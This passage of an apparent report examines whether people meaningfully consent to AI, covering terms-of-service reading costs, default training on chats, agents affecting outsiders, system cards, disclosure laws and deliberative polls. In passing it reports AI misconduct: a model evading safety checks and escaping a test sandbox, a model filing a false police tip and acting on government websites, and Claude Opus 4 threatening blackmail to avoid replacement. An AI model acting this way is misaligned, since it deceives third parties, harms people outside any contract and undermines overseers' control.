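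Impatience is only part of the explanation. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated what it would take to read everything. The median privacy policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, or ten minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, which gives:

1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

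McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading the privacy policies of the sites they visit would take Americans 244 hours a year each, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when they spent an average of 72 minutes a day online. They valued this time at $781 billion a year nationwide, when all American online advertising was worth about $21 billion. The number of sites is a rough extrapolation from monthly figures, and nobody needs to study the policy of every site they visit only once. According to *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017), even Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

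### Reading the terms of one AI assistant

An American who wants to know what she agrees to when she uses ChatGPT needs to read at least four documents. The Terms of Use are the main contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features, and its *Usage policies* (2026) list what users may not do. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is not part of the contract, but the company advises users to read it. The table gives each document's approximate length and its reading time at 250 words a minute.

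| Document | Words | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of Use | 3,300 | 13 |
| Service terms | 2,700 | 11 |
| US privacy policy | 4,200 | 17 |
| Usage policies | 1,800 | 7 |
| Total | 12,000 | 48 |

Someone who only chats with the assistant could save a few minutes by skipping the parts for software developers. But legal text takes longer to read than ordinary prose, and users also agree to follow "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies" that OpenAI makes available. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists 38 documents, though many concern advertisers, businesses or job applicants.

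Reading OpenAI's documents takes 48 minutes, which is reasonable for a product someone uses every day, but that person also has contracts with a bank, a phone company, an employer's software suppliers and many others. Reading documents of that length for fifty services would take 40 hours, a full working week, and the documents keep changing. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded new sections in OpenAI's service terms on 2 June, 13 June and 11 September 2026, and OpenAI updated them again on 13 November. Its new usage policies took effect a week later. OpenAI had announced those policies a month in advance and published a short summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which is better notice than most companies give.

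### Why simpler terms do not solve the problem

Regulators often respond by asking companies for shorter, plainer documents. McDonald and Cranor's results give some reason to doubt that this saves much time. They gave each of 212 people one of six privacy policies, from 928 to 6,329 words long, and asked them to answer five questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The median time per policy ranged only from 18 to 26 minutes, although the longest policy was nearly seven times as long as the shortest.

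The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider explain in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) why simplifying disclosures disappoints. Disclosures are complicated because they describe complicated things, and even a plainly worded short account of a mortgage leaves out facts that some borrowers need. Disclosures also compete with one another for people's time. Every regulator can fairly argue that its own notice takes only a few minutes to read, but nobody is responsible for the total time they all take.

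In a 2013 article about what he called privacy self-management, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued that even a patient and well-informed person cannot judge the risk of handing over one piece of data, because the harm usually depends on what companies later combine it with. For example, someone might reasonably tell a chatbot about her insomnia, and in another conversation mention her new medicine and her employer. When she mentioned her insomnia, she could not have known what the three facts would reveal together.

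Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe a dilemma they call the transparency paradox. A notice short enough for people to understand leaves out the details that determine whether the practice is harmful, such as who receives the data and what they do with it. If the company includes those details, people stop reading. In AI training, for example, "We may use your chats to improve our models" is clear, but it leaves out whether a person will read the chats, how long the company will keep them, and whether a model might later repeat something from them. A full explanation would fill many pages, and even the developers may not know the answers for some of the risks.

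An AI assistant can now summarise a contract in seconds and answer questions about it, which solves much of the reading problem for anyone who thinks to ask. The paradox remains, however, because the assistant has to choose what to leave out. Ayres and Schwartz suggest that companies find out what their customers expect and warn them only about terms that are worse than that. This would probably have helped the NameDrop students, although users who understand all the terms still can't change them.

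### How chats became training data

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 documents covering the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They included supplementary policies and help pages because the main privacy policies often left out essential facts. They sorted the provisions by hand, mostly according to the requirements of California's privacy law.

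All six companies appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention this, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a way to opt out, Meta offered no clear one, and the researchers thought Google's was hard to find. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the companies appeared to train on conversations with teenagers, who cannot legally consent for themselves, though Google did so only if the teenager opted in. The study covers what the companies disclosed in mid-2025, which may differ from what they did.

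Anthropic had been the exception, training on consumers' chats only if they explicitly opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would use their chats unless they opted out, and that it would keep the chats of those who did not opt out for five years instead of thirty days. OpenAI kept the same kind of default in its September 2026 privacy policy. Deleting a conversation does not always keep it out of training, because OpenAI may already have separated it from the user's account and used it to improve its models.

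Most people leave default settings alone, so the choice of default largely decides how many people "agree". King and colleagues found that the companies they studied usually exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in. The technology therefore doesn't require companies to train on consumers' data by default. OpenAI labels the consumer setting "Improve the model for everyone", and the researchers object that this label makes people feel guilty about refusing. A company that wanted to know whether people consented could leave the setting off by default and see how many turned it on.

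European law gives people more protection but does not always require their consent. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by adults in the EU and on their conversations with its chatbot. It relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's interests do not outweigh the company's. People could object by filling in a form.

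In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta's plan before it began. On a preliminary assessment, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because it did not consider the matter urgent enough for an emergency order. Neither ruling depended on users having agreed. The objection form gives people a real way to refuse, which many Americans do not have, but Meta treats the silence of everyone who never noticed the announcement as permission.

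### Agents that deal with other people

A chatbot mostly affects its user, at least at first, but a personal agent acts on the user's behalf among people who have no contract with its maker. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). The agents can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for an instruction each time.

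Under OpenAI's Service terms, users are responsible for what their Dots do, share and buy. They must also give clear instructions, set limits and review the agent's actions and messages as carefully as the task requires. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between OpenAI and its customers, although people pay for an agent partly so that they don't have to watch it.

The people the agent deals with are outside that arrangement. Suppose an agent writes to a plumber about a bill, misreads his reply and posts a false complaint about him on a review site. The plumber never accepted OpenAI's terms. Nobody asked him whether he wanted to negotiate with software, and he may not have known that he was doing so. He is better off than the customer in one respect, because a contract can't normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. He can still go to court against the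 customer, or against OpenAI if the law gives him a claim.

AI agents also weaken the idea that a click expresses anyone's will, because an agent opening an account for its user may press "I agree" itself. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms or knew what the software was doing.

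### Why individual agreements do not add up to public consent

Even if all of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users read all 12,000 words of the terms, understood them and gladly agreed, each would have given OpenAI permission only to handle their own chats and account in certain ways. OpenAI would still not have consent from anyone else, or consent from anyone to AI's effects on society as a whole.

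Some people are subject to these arrangements because of someone else's decision. If a ChatGPT user connects her phone's address book, OpenAI uploads information about her contacts, including those who have never used its products. Meta has acknowledged that its training data may include people without accounts, for example when they appear in a friend's photo, so a person's objection cannot fully protect them. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, it accepts a contract that makes it responsible for getting any necessary consent from them. Patients may not know that their hospital has bought the healthcare version.

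OpenAI's Usage policies protect outsiders by forbidding users to build facial recognition databases without people's consent, score people on their social behaviour, or automate high-stakes decisions about matters such as housing and jobs without human review. But users promise OpenAI, not the people at risk, that they will follow these rules. If a landlord lets the model reject tenants without human review, OpenAI can close his account. A rejected tenant may have a claim under housing law, but she probably can't enforce the policy herself. The Terms of Use do extend their limits on liability to some outsiders, namely OpenAI's affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors. OpenAI can also approve exceptions to the Usage policies for particular partners without asking the people the policies protect.

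Other people's consent can also make a person's refusal useless. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority. They cite the retailer Target, which reportedly studied the purchases of women who had joined its baby registry and used the patterns to guess which other customers were pregnant. Those customers had not volunteered the information, and no privacy setting would have helped them, because Target inferred it from what similar people had bought. Language models can draw similar inferences from ordinary text, including about people who have never used one. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, whom Rakova and colleagues quote, concludes that individual rights cannot address effects on whole populations.

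The largest effects of AI don't depend on any one person's data. A translator who refused an AI system's terms may still lose most of her work because her clients accepted them and subscribed. This does not prove that anyone wronged her, since businesses do not ordinarily need permission to compete. But her clients' clicks are not evidence that she agreed to the change, and neither is her own click if she later subscribes to keep up.

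Defenders of markets can reply that individual choices influence companies when enough people make them. In 2023, users of the video-call service Zoom noticed that it had changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it train AI on their calls. Their anger spread quickly, and Zoom promised not to do so. Rakova, in *Engaging on Responsible AI terms*, cites the case as an example of how companies can quietly change their terms. The case also suggests that one reader with a large audience can sometimes do what the tiny minority in Bakos's study could not. After a public outcry, OpenAI likewise withdrew a feature that let search engines find chats people had shared.

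Pressure of this kind works best when people can switch to another company. When six large developers all use conversations by default, a customer who objects gains little by switching between them. People who were never customers have no subscription to cancel. The company can also ignore complaints or reintroduce a withdrawn change later, as long as it gives whatever notice it has promised.

Rakova and colleagues propose writing the terms with the communities that a system affects, including people with little power, and giving them ways to complain and to refuse. They tried this in a workshop with a South African start-up that uses AI to help people report gender-based violence. The approach seems promising for a service with an identifiable community, whose members know what could go wrong. A general-purpose assistant affects almost everyone, so writing its terms this way would require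 a way to choose people to represent the whole public and some assurance that the company would accept a refusal.

At present, a person who rejects an AI company's terms can only decline to use its product herself. After closing her account, she may still receive messages from other people's AI agents, apply to employers who use the company's model to sort applications, and live under a government that has bought it.

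## System cards as notice to the public

AI developers post system cards online, where anyone can read them, including people who have never accepted the company's terms. Of the three devices, the system card is therefore the only one in which an AI company explains itself to people who are not its customers. The format began, though, as a way for engineers to inform other engineers.

### From the model card to the system card

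The machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of documentation, says they wanted developers to state what a model was for, how well it worked for different groups of people and what its known limitations were, so that others could judge it before adopting it. For example, a company considering software that detects smiles in photographs could check whether it made more mistakes with older women than with young men. Model cards were meant for readers who were deciding whether to use a model and who usually had enough training to decide.

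*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that most such documents still help developers and engineers more than anyone else. Even those readers often get little information about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 65 percent covered safety testing and about 60 percent covered bias, though often only superficially. More than 80 percent had nothing on how the model reaches its outputs.

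The largest developers made their cards longer and wrote more about danger. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described harmful answers that testers had drawn out of the model and how OpenAI had changed the model in response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 added assessments of the models' alignment (whether they pursue aims their developers did not intend) and welfare. That card had about 120 pages, and the one for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had 319. A regular reviewer of these documents admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of the 319-page card.

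### What one card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for a single model, is dated 1 September. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and hacking, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer blocks. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the system card for 5.2 has nearly the same parts.

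| Part of the 5.1 card | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Title, summary and list of contents | 10 | |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, paid data workers, outside testing |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research |
| Hacking | 14 | What the model can do, and how well the safeguards hold |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Child safety, suicide, political bias, elections |
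| Agents | 13 | Criminal use, and attacks that hijack an agent |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, honesty, evading oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Abilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, medicine |
| Appendix | 5 or more | Interview questions and a list of blocked websites |

At a minute a page, the whole card would take three and a half hours to read, more than four times as long as the documents that govern ChatGPT. Most people would stop at the four-page summary, which is also hard to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The summary's paragraph on agents scores about 23, more years than most people need to earn a doctorate.

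The formula is crude and other paragraphs are easier, but the vocabulary would still stop many readers. In that paragraph Anthropic reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with harmful manipulation on a test of AI-run influence campaigns. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive, partly because "the evaluation appears saturated", meaning the test has become too easy to be informative. Voters have good reason to care about this finding, but few would recognise it from Anthropic's wording.

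A persistent reader would find the card surprisingly frank. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic monitored, the model got around safety checks while trying to finish a user's task. The company also rates the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low". It had explained this change in an August risk report, after incidents in its own security tests made it less certain. Anthropic released the model anyway, which may have been reasonable, but it did not need the public's agreement to do so.

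Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside specialists for the rest, including several biosecurity groups and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It says that it considers their results when deciding whether to launch a model. One testing partner saw the model break out of the restricted environment it was supposed to work in, and Anthropic included the incident in the system card, rating it as low in severity.

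The card leaves out a good deal. Anthropic describes its training data in one paragraph, which mentions public web pages, private datasets and text written by other models but names no particular source. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June release, lists the model's size, design and training methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose. Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report, published with redactions, for its full argument about risk. Some of these gaps protect trade secrets, and others keep dangerous details from people who would misuse them.

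The card also has no section on what might happen to people who do work such as legal tasks and spreadsheets for a living, although forty of its 210 pages describe how well the model does that work. Nothing in the card explains what the company expects to happen to the jobs of translators or paralegals, for example. It also has no section on the electricity that the model uses.

Timing limits the card as much as length does. Anthropic publishes a system card alongside each release, whereas a US agency that proposes a rule usually gives people thirty or sixty days to respond before it decides. The company sometimes corrects a card later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, lists changes made two days later, including a revised account of one set of safeguards. In April the company corrected Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview after one day,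 because the card had misattributed a quotation from another model and used an outdated version of an outside group's findings. Anthropic deserves credit for these corrections, but people who downloaded a card on the first day would not have known about them.

### How much companies disclose

The best measure of disclosure across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other institutions. A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many uses. A company earns one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers thirteen companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven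 of them submitted reports on themselves and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The researchers changed some of the criteria and added companies in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain. IBM scored 95. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to the report, neither shared anything about the risks of its models or its efforts to reduce them, and all thirteen companies disclosed little or nothing about their models' effects on society.

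In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the other nine, earning about five times as many points on average on questions about how they built their models. One likely reason is that corporate buyers can refuse to sign until they get answers. The developers that train on consumers' chats by default, but not on business customers' data, seem to be responding to the same pressure.

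The index is a limited measure of public notice because it counts a fact as available even if the fact appears only on page 200 of a technical document. The researchers also assessed models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, before the main disclosure laws took effect.

In 2025, some developers published system cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. In each case, people could use the model, or be affected by someone else's use of it, before its developer had explained the risks.

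Few system cards stay current after a model is released. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that developers should update them as software companies update their records of known flaws, by logging failures and fixes. It also criticises most cards for describing the model but not the rest of the product, including who has access and how long the company keeps records. Those details often matter more to outsiders than the model's test scores.

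### What the law makes companies publish

Until 2025, AI companies mostly decided for themselves whether to publish this information. In a finding in SB 53, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York and the European Union have also adopted disclosure rules. All three regimes separate information the public may see from information only officials receive.

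| Rules | For the public | For officials | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its catastrophic risks | Serious incidents, and risks from models that a company uses internally | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and other disclosures close to California's | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; due to take effect in January 2027 |
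| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data, and shortened safety documents where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Full safety reports, technical documentation and serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. Anthropic writes in the September card that it follows a single compliance framework for both the code and the Californian law.

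SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law would not cover an equally capable model trained with less computing power. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but members of the public cannot sue under these provisions.

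The secrecy has a reasonable purpose. A full account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat the attack, and companies would probably tell officials less if every incident report became public. But SB 53 lets a developer wait until release to publish its report on a new model. A developer that honestly announces a catastrophic risk and accurately describes its safeguards has complied with that part of the law. The public gets more reliable notice than before but no more time to respond.

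### Whether a readable card would help

If length and jargon were the main obstacles, a better document could remove them. Bogucka and colleagues, most of them at Nokia's research laboratory, designed one called the Impact Assessment Card. It describes a single use of AI in plain words, covering its purpose, benefits and risks, and what the operator has done about those risks. It also tells people where to report problems. Twelve people in three focus groups, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, helped to design it.

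The researchers then tested a refined version online with 235 people. Some were AI developers or compliance experts, and the rest were members of the public chosen to reflect the US population by age, sex and race. They gave each participant either the card or a full impact assessment report, and asked for an email arguing for or against adopting an AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. All three groups also preferred the card to the report, and the public liked it most.

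This is good evidence that plain documents help people argue about a particular use of AI, though the researchers were testing their own design. It is weaker evidence about system cards. A camera system that looks for crime in public places, one of the uses the researchers considered, has an operator and a setting, so its risks fit on a page. A general-purpose model can write poems, screen tenants and plan a cyberattack, so a page on its risks would have to be very vague or very selective. This is the transparency paradox that Barocas and Nissenbaum found in privacy notices. Bogucka and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people found shorter model cards easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less.

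The participants also had someone to write to, since their task imitated the work of a compliance expert, who might email an ethics committee to recommend an AI system or advise against it. Someone who reads a plain one-page card for Fable 5.1 and concludes that Anthropic should not have released it has no such committee. They can write to Anthropic, which may read the message but has no duty to reply.

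The British innovation charity Nesta tried including public opinion in a label for AI tools. Its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) rates Consult, the government's tool for sorting responses to its consultations. Nesta brought together 144 people, broadly reflective of the British public, in 18 small groups. They heard how Consult works, discussed its risks and possible safeguards, and answered questions before and after.

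Of the participants, 67 percent agreed that Consult would benefit consultations and 10 percent disagreed. Forty-five percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while 29 percent thought the risks were greater. Human oversight was the most popular safeguard, chosen by 85 percent. More than three-quarters still worried that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it. Many groups were uneasy that the tool relied on a model from OpenAI, an American company. The government team behind Consult accepted Nesta's recommendations and replied that it was already testing alternatives.

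Nesta's exercise went further than a system card in two ways. The developers answered the public's objections in writing, and Nesta required a new assessment if they removed human checks or let Consult make recommendations. They would then also have to "secure renewed public acceptance". But Nesta's label is advisory, so the developers could ignore these requirements. Consult is also a modest tool with one job, and participants said they liked it partly for that reason.

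The label cannot convey the understanding that participants gained from a session of explanation and argument. Someone who sees it learns that most of 144 strangers were satisfied. That may be a sensible reason to trust the tool, like a restaurant's hygiene rating, but she still won't know whether she would have agreed. Several of Nesta's groups worried that telling the public about the AI might put people off responding to consultations, but they still wanted the government to disclose it.

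### Notice after outsiders were affected

A card published at release also cannot warn people about later events. Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder through their public tip website. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description in the area, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

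Anthropic did not find out about the false tip for more than two months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the company told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip. Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). At most about nineteen days can have passed between its discovery and its call to the police, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

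The tip did little harm because the police's system had marked it as spam. But the people it could have harmed, such as a murder victim's family or a man who happened to fit the description, had no dealings with Anthropic. These episodes happened while the company was testing its models or using them internally, and no customer was involved. Neither reading Haiku 4.5's system card nor declining to use the product would have helped those people.

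Anthropic's report also covers other cases, some of them on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. The company considers the effects minimal. It notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's residents know about their city's case because the police issued a statement, but people who use the other websites cannot tell whether an AI model interfered with those sites.

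Anthropic presents the report as part of an effort to publish more about its models' behaviour between system cards, and seems to have published it voluntarily. California's duty to report critical safety incidents probably did not apply, because the law reserves that term for events such as deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. Voluntary notice is valuable, and according to Prokerala, this report prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. But the people most likely to be affected next time still depend on a company noticing what its models have done.

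### What expert readers can do with a card

The best defence of system cards is that the public does not need to read them. Few investors read a company's full accounts, but analysts do, which makes dishonesty risky for the company. Likewise, a handful of specialists can read a 200-page system card and warn everyone else about problems. This is the informed minority argument from the economics of contracts, and it works better for system cards than for software licences because some people do read system cards.

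Journalists bring some of the findings to the public. The May 2025 card described a test in which Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. News organisations around the world reported it, and millions of people learned something they would never have found in the card itself.

Specialists can also dispute a developer's conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the November card section by section within two days of the release. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was not capable enough in biology to need the company's highest level of precaution, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. He also thought Anthropic should have treated its threshold for models that could dramatically speed up AI research as crossed. In the September card, Anthropic had given two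 reasons why version 5.1 had not reached that threshold, one of which was that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period. Days before the 5.2 release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

Without the cards, he could not have compared Anthropic's reasoning with METR's estimate. He could publish his objection for competitors, officials and Anthropic's own staff to read. But before he wrote it, Anthropic had already set the threshold, decided that the model fell short of it, and started selling the model.

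Outside experts also have to take much of the evidence on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, and cites analyses suggesting that such reporting has got worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the materials evaluators would need to check a developer's safety claims, including test transcripts, incident logs, board minutes and unredacted reports. With these, evaluators might find that a developer had tested its safeguards only against weak attacks. If the system card reported those tests as a success, readers could not tell that the attacks were weak unless the developer chose to describe them fully.

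Few readers of a system card can do more than object. A business customer can demand more information or buy from someone else. California's attorney general can act against a developer that publishes nothing or misleads people about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model because the risk is too high. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The US government stopped Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after the date on the model's 319-page card, but reportedly because of what Amazon researchers had found in their own tests. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* notes that the card stayed online throughout the suspension.

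## What people say after deliberation, and whether it is consent

A system card reaches people after a company has decided to release a model, and they usually read it alone. A deliberative poll tries to consult people earlier and in groups. The organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist, proposed the method in 1988 because he thought ordinary polls mostly recorded answers to questions that people had hardly considered. He directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which has run a series of these polls on AI since 2023, most of them with Meta.

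### One poll from start to finish

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on chatbots that Meta held in October 2023. The polling company YouGov first interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, four countries that Meta had chosen. Of these, 5,476 were interested in a weekend of online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, to answer the same surveys without any discussion. In the end 1,545 people took part, about 9 percent of those interviewed.

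The participants received a briefing on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against them, which an advisory committee had checked. They met by video in groups of eight to ten, according to Meta. Software developed at Stanford moderated the groups, keeping a queue of speakers, prompting quiet people and intervening if anyone was rude. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, many of them supplied by the committee. The experts answered in a session for everyone. After the weekend, the participants and the control group filled in a second survey.

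The control group is necessary because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the discussions. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average support, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5.11 to 4.15. In the control group it also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. The effect of the forum is the difference between the two changes:

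(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

More than a third of the fall among participants would therefore probably have happened without the forum.

That was the largest effect in the United States. Chang and colleagues compared 36 proposals in this way and found statistically significant effects on only four in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. With 36 comparisons, about two would pass the usual threshold by chance. Most American opinions changed little over the weekend. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that survives two days of counter-arguments is also worth knowing about.

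### What the margin of error leaves out

In November 2025 Meta and the lab held a forum on AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees and hears and pass it to an AI assistant. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 319 Americans took part. If the organisers had drawn them at random from the whole population, the margin of error for a result near 50 percent would have been:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 319) ≈ 0.055

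That means that about 95 out of 100 such samples would come within 5.5 percentage points of the true figure.

Recruitment for these forums is less random than the formula assumes. Meta uses polling firms to find participants, and for the 2023 forum YouGov recruited from its online panel, which people join by choice. Panel members then had to volunteer for a weekend of discussion about AI and attend it. The control group cannot reveal any resulting bias, because the organisers drew it from the same volunteers.

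YouGov tried to correct the imbalance by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily if too few people like them took part. It weighted by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race, but not by interest in AI. Even with weighting, 59.5 percent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the forum. That July, the Pew Research Center had found that only 18 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Pew's question was narrower, but that can hardly explain a gap of about forty points.

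Suppose the public is evenly split on a question, but people on one side are a quarter more likely to join a panel, volunteer and turn up. The poll would show a split of about 56 to 44. That error is as large as the margin of error, and recruiting more people in the same way would not reduce it. Deliberative polls are still a much better guide to opinion than the comments sent to the White House, which came only from people who chose to write. But Chang and colleagues go too far when they call their results generalizable to each country's population.

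### What the organisers asked

The organisers of each poll wrote the proposals that participants discussed. The table shows what participants were asked, and how far they could reject the technology itself, in five polls and in a Swiss citizens' assembly that worked differently.

| Event | Who took part | Subject | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | Particular uses and features |
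| Meta, October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users | Particular features |
| Stanford lab, October 2025 | 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado | How the law should treat algorithms that make decisions about people | The law under discussion regulated these systems but did not ban them |
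| Six companies and Stanford, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | How people should use AI agents | Particular uses |
| Meta, November 2025 | 319 people in the US, and others in India | Who should control AI glasses | Particular features |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 people | Whatever the members chose | Yes, as a recommendation |

Participants were willing to reject proposals when given the option. After deliberation at the 2023 forum, 52 percent of American and 62 percent of German participants opposed using past conversations without users' knowledge. If users were told and could delete their history, 78 percent of the Americans and 81 percent of the Germans were in favour. In all four countries, participants' average rating was 7.5 to 8 out of 10 for training chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, and below 5 for letting informed users have romantic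 relationships with them.

The 2024 forum had a control group of 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants discussed nineteen proposals. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted users to make an active choice about what an agent remembers, instead of a default setting or a single request. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", and adds that people wanted transparency and user controls. But participants who preferred an active choice to a default were setting a condition on their support, and a company that changes the default no longer has that support.

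The glasses forum has the most detailed published results. Participants rated each proposal separately, so the figures for rival proposals add up to more than 100.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls when the glasses process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| The glasses are always processing and decide for themselves when to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
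| In public, people decide for themselves how to use them | 59.2% | 67.9% | 10.7% | 1.7% |
| In public, governments decide | 31.6% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| In public, companies decide | 22.7% | 23.9% | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| In public, there are no rules | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| At work or school, the workplace or school decides | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% |

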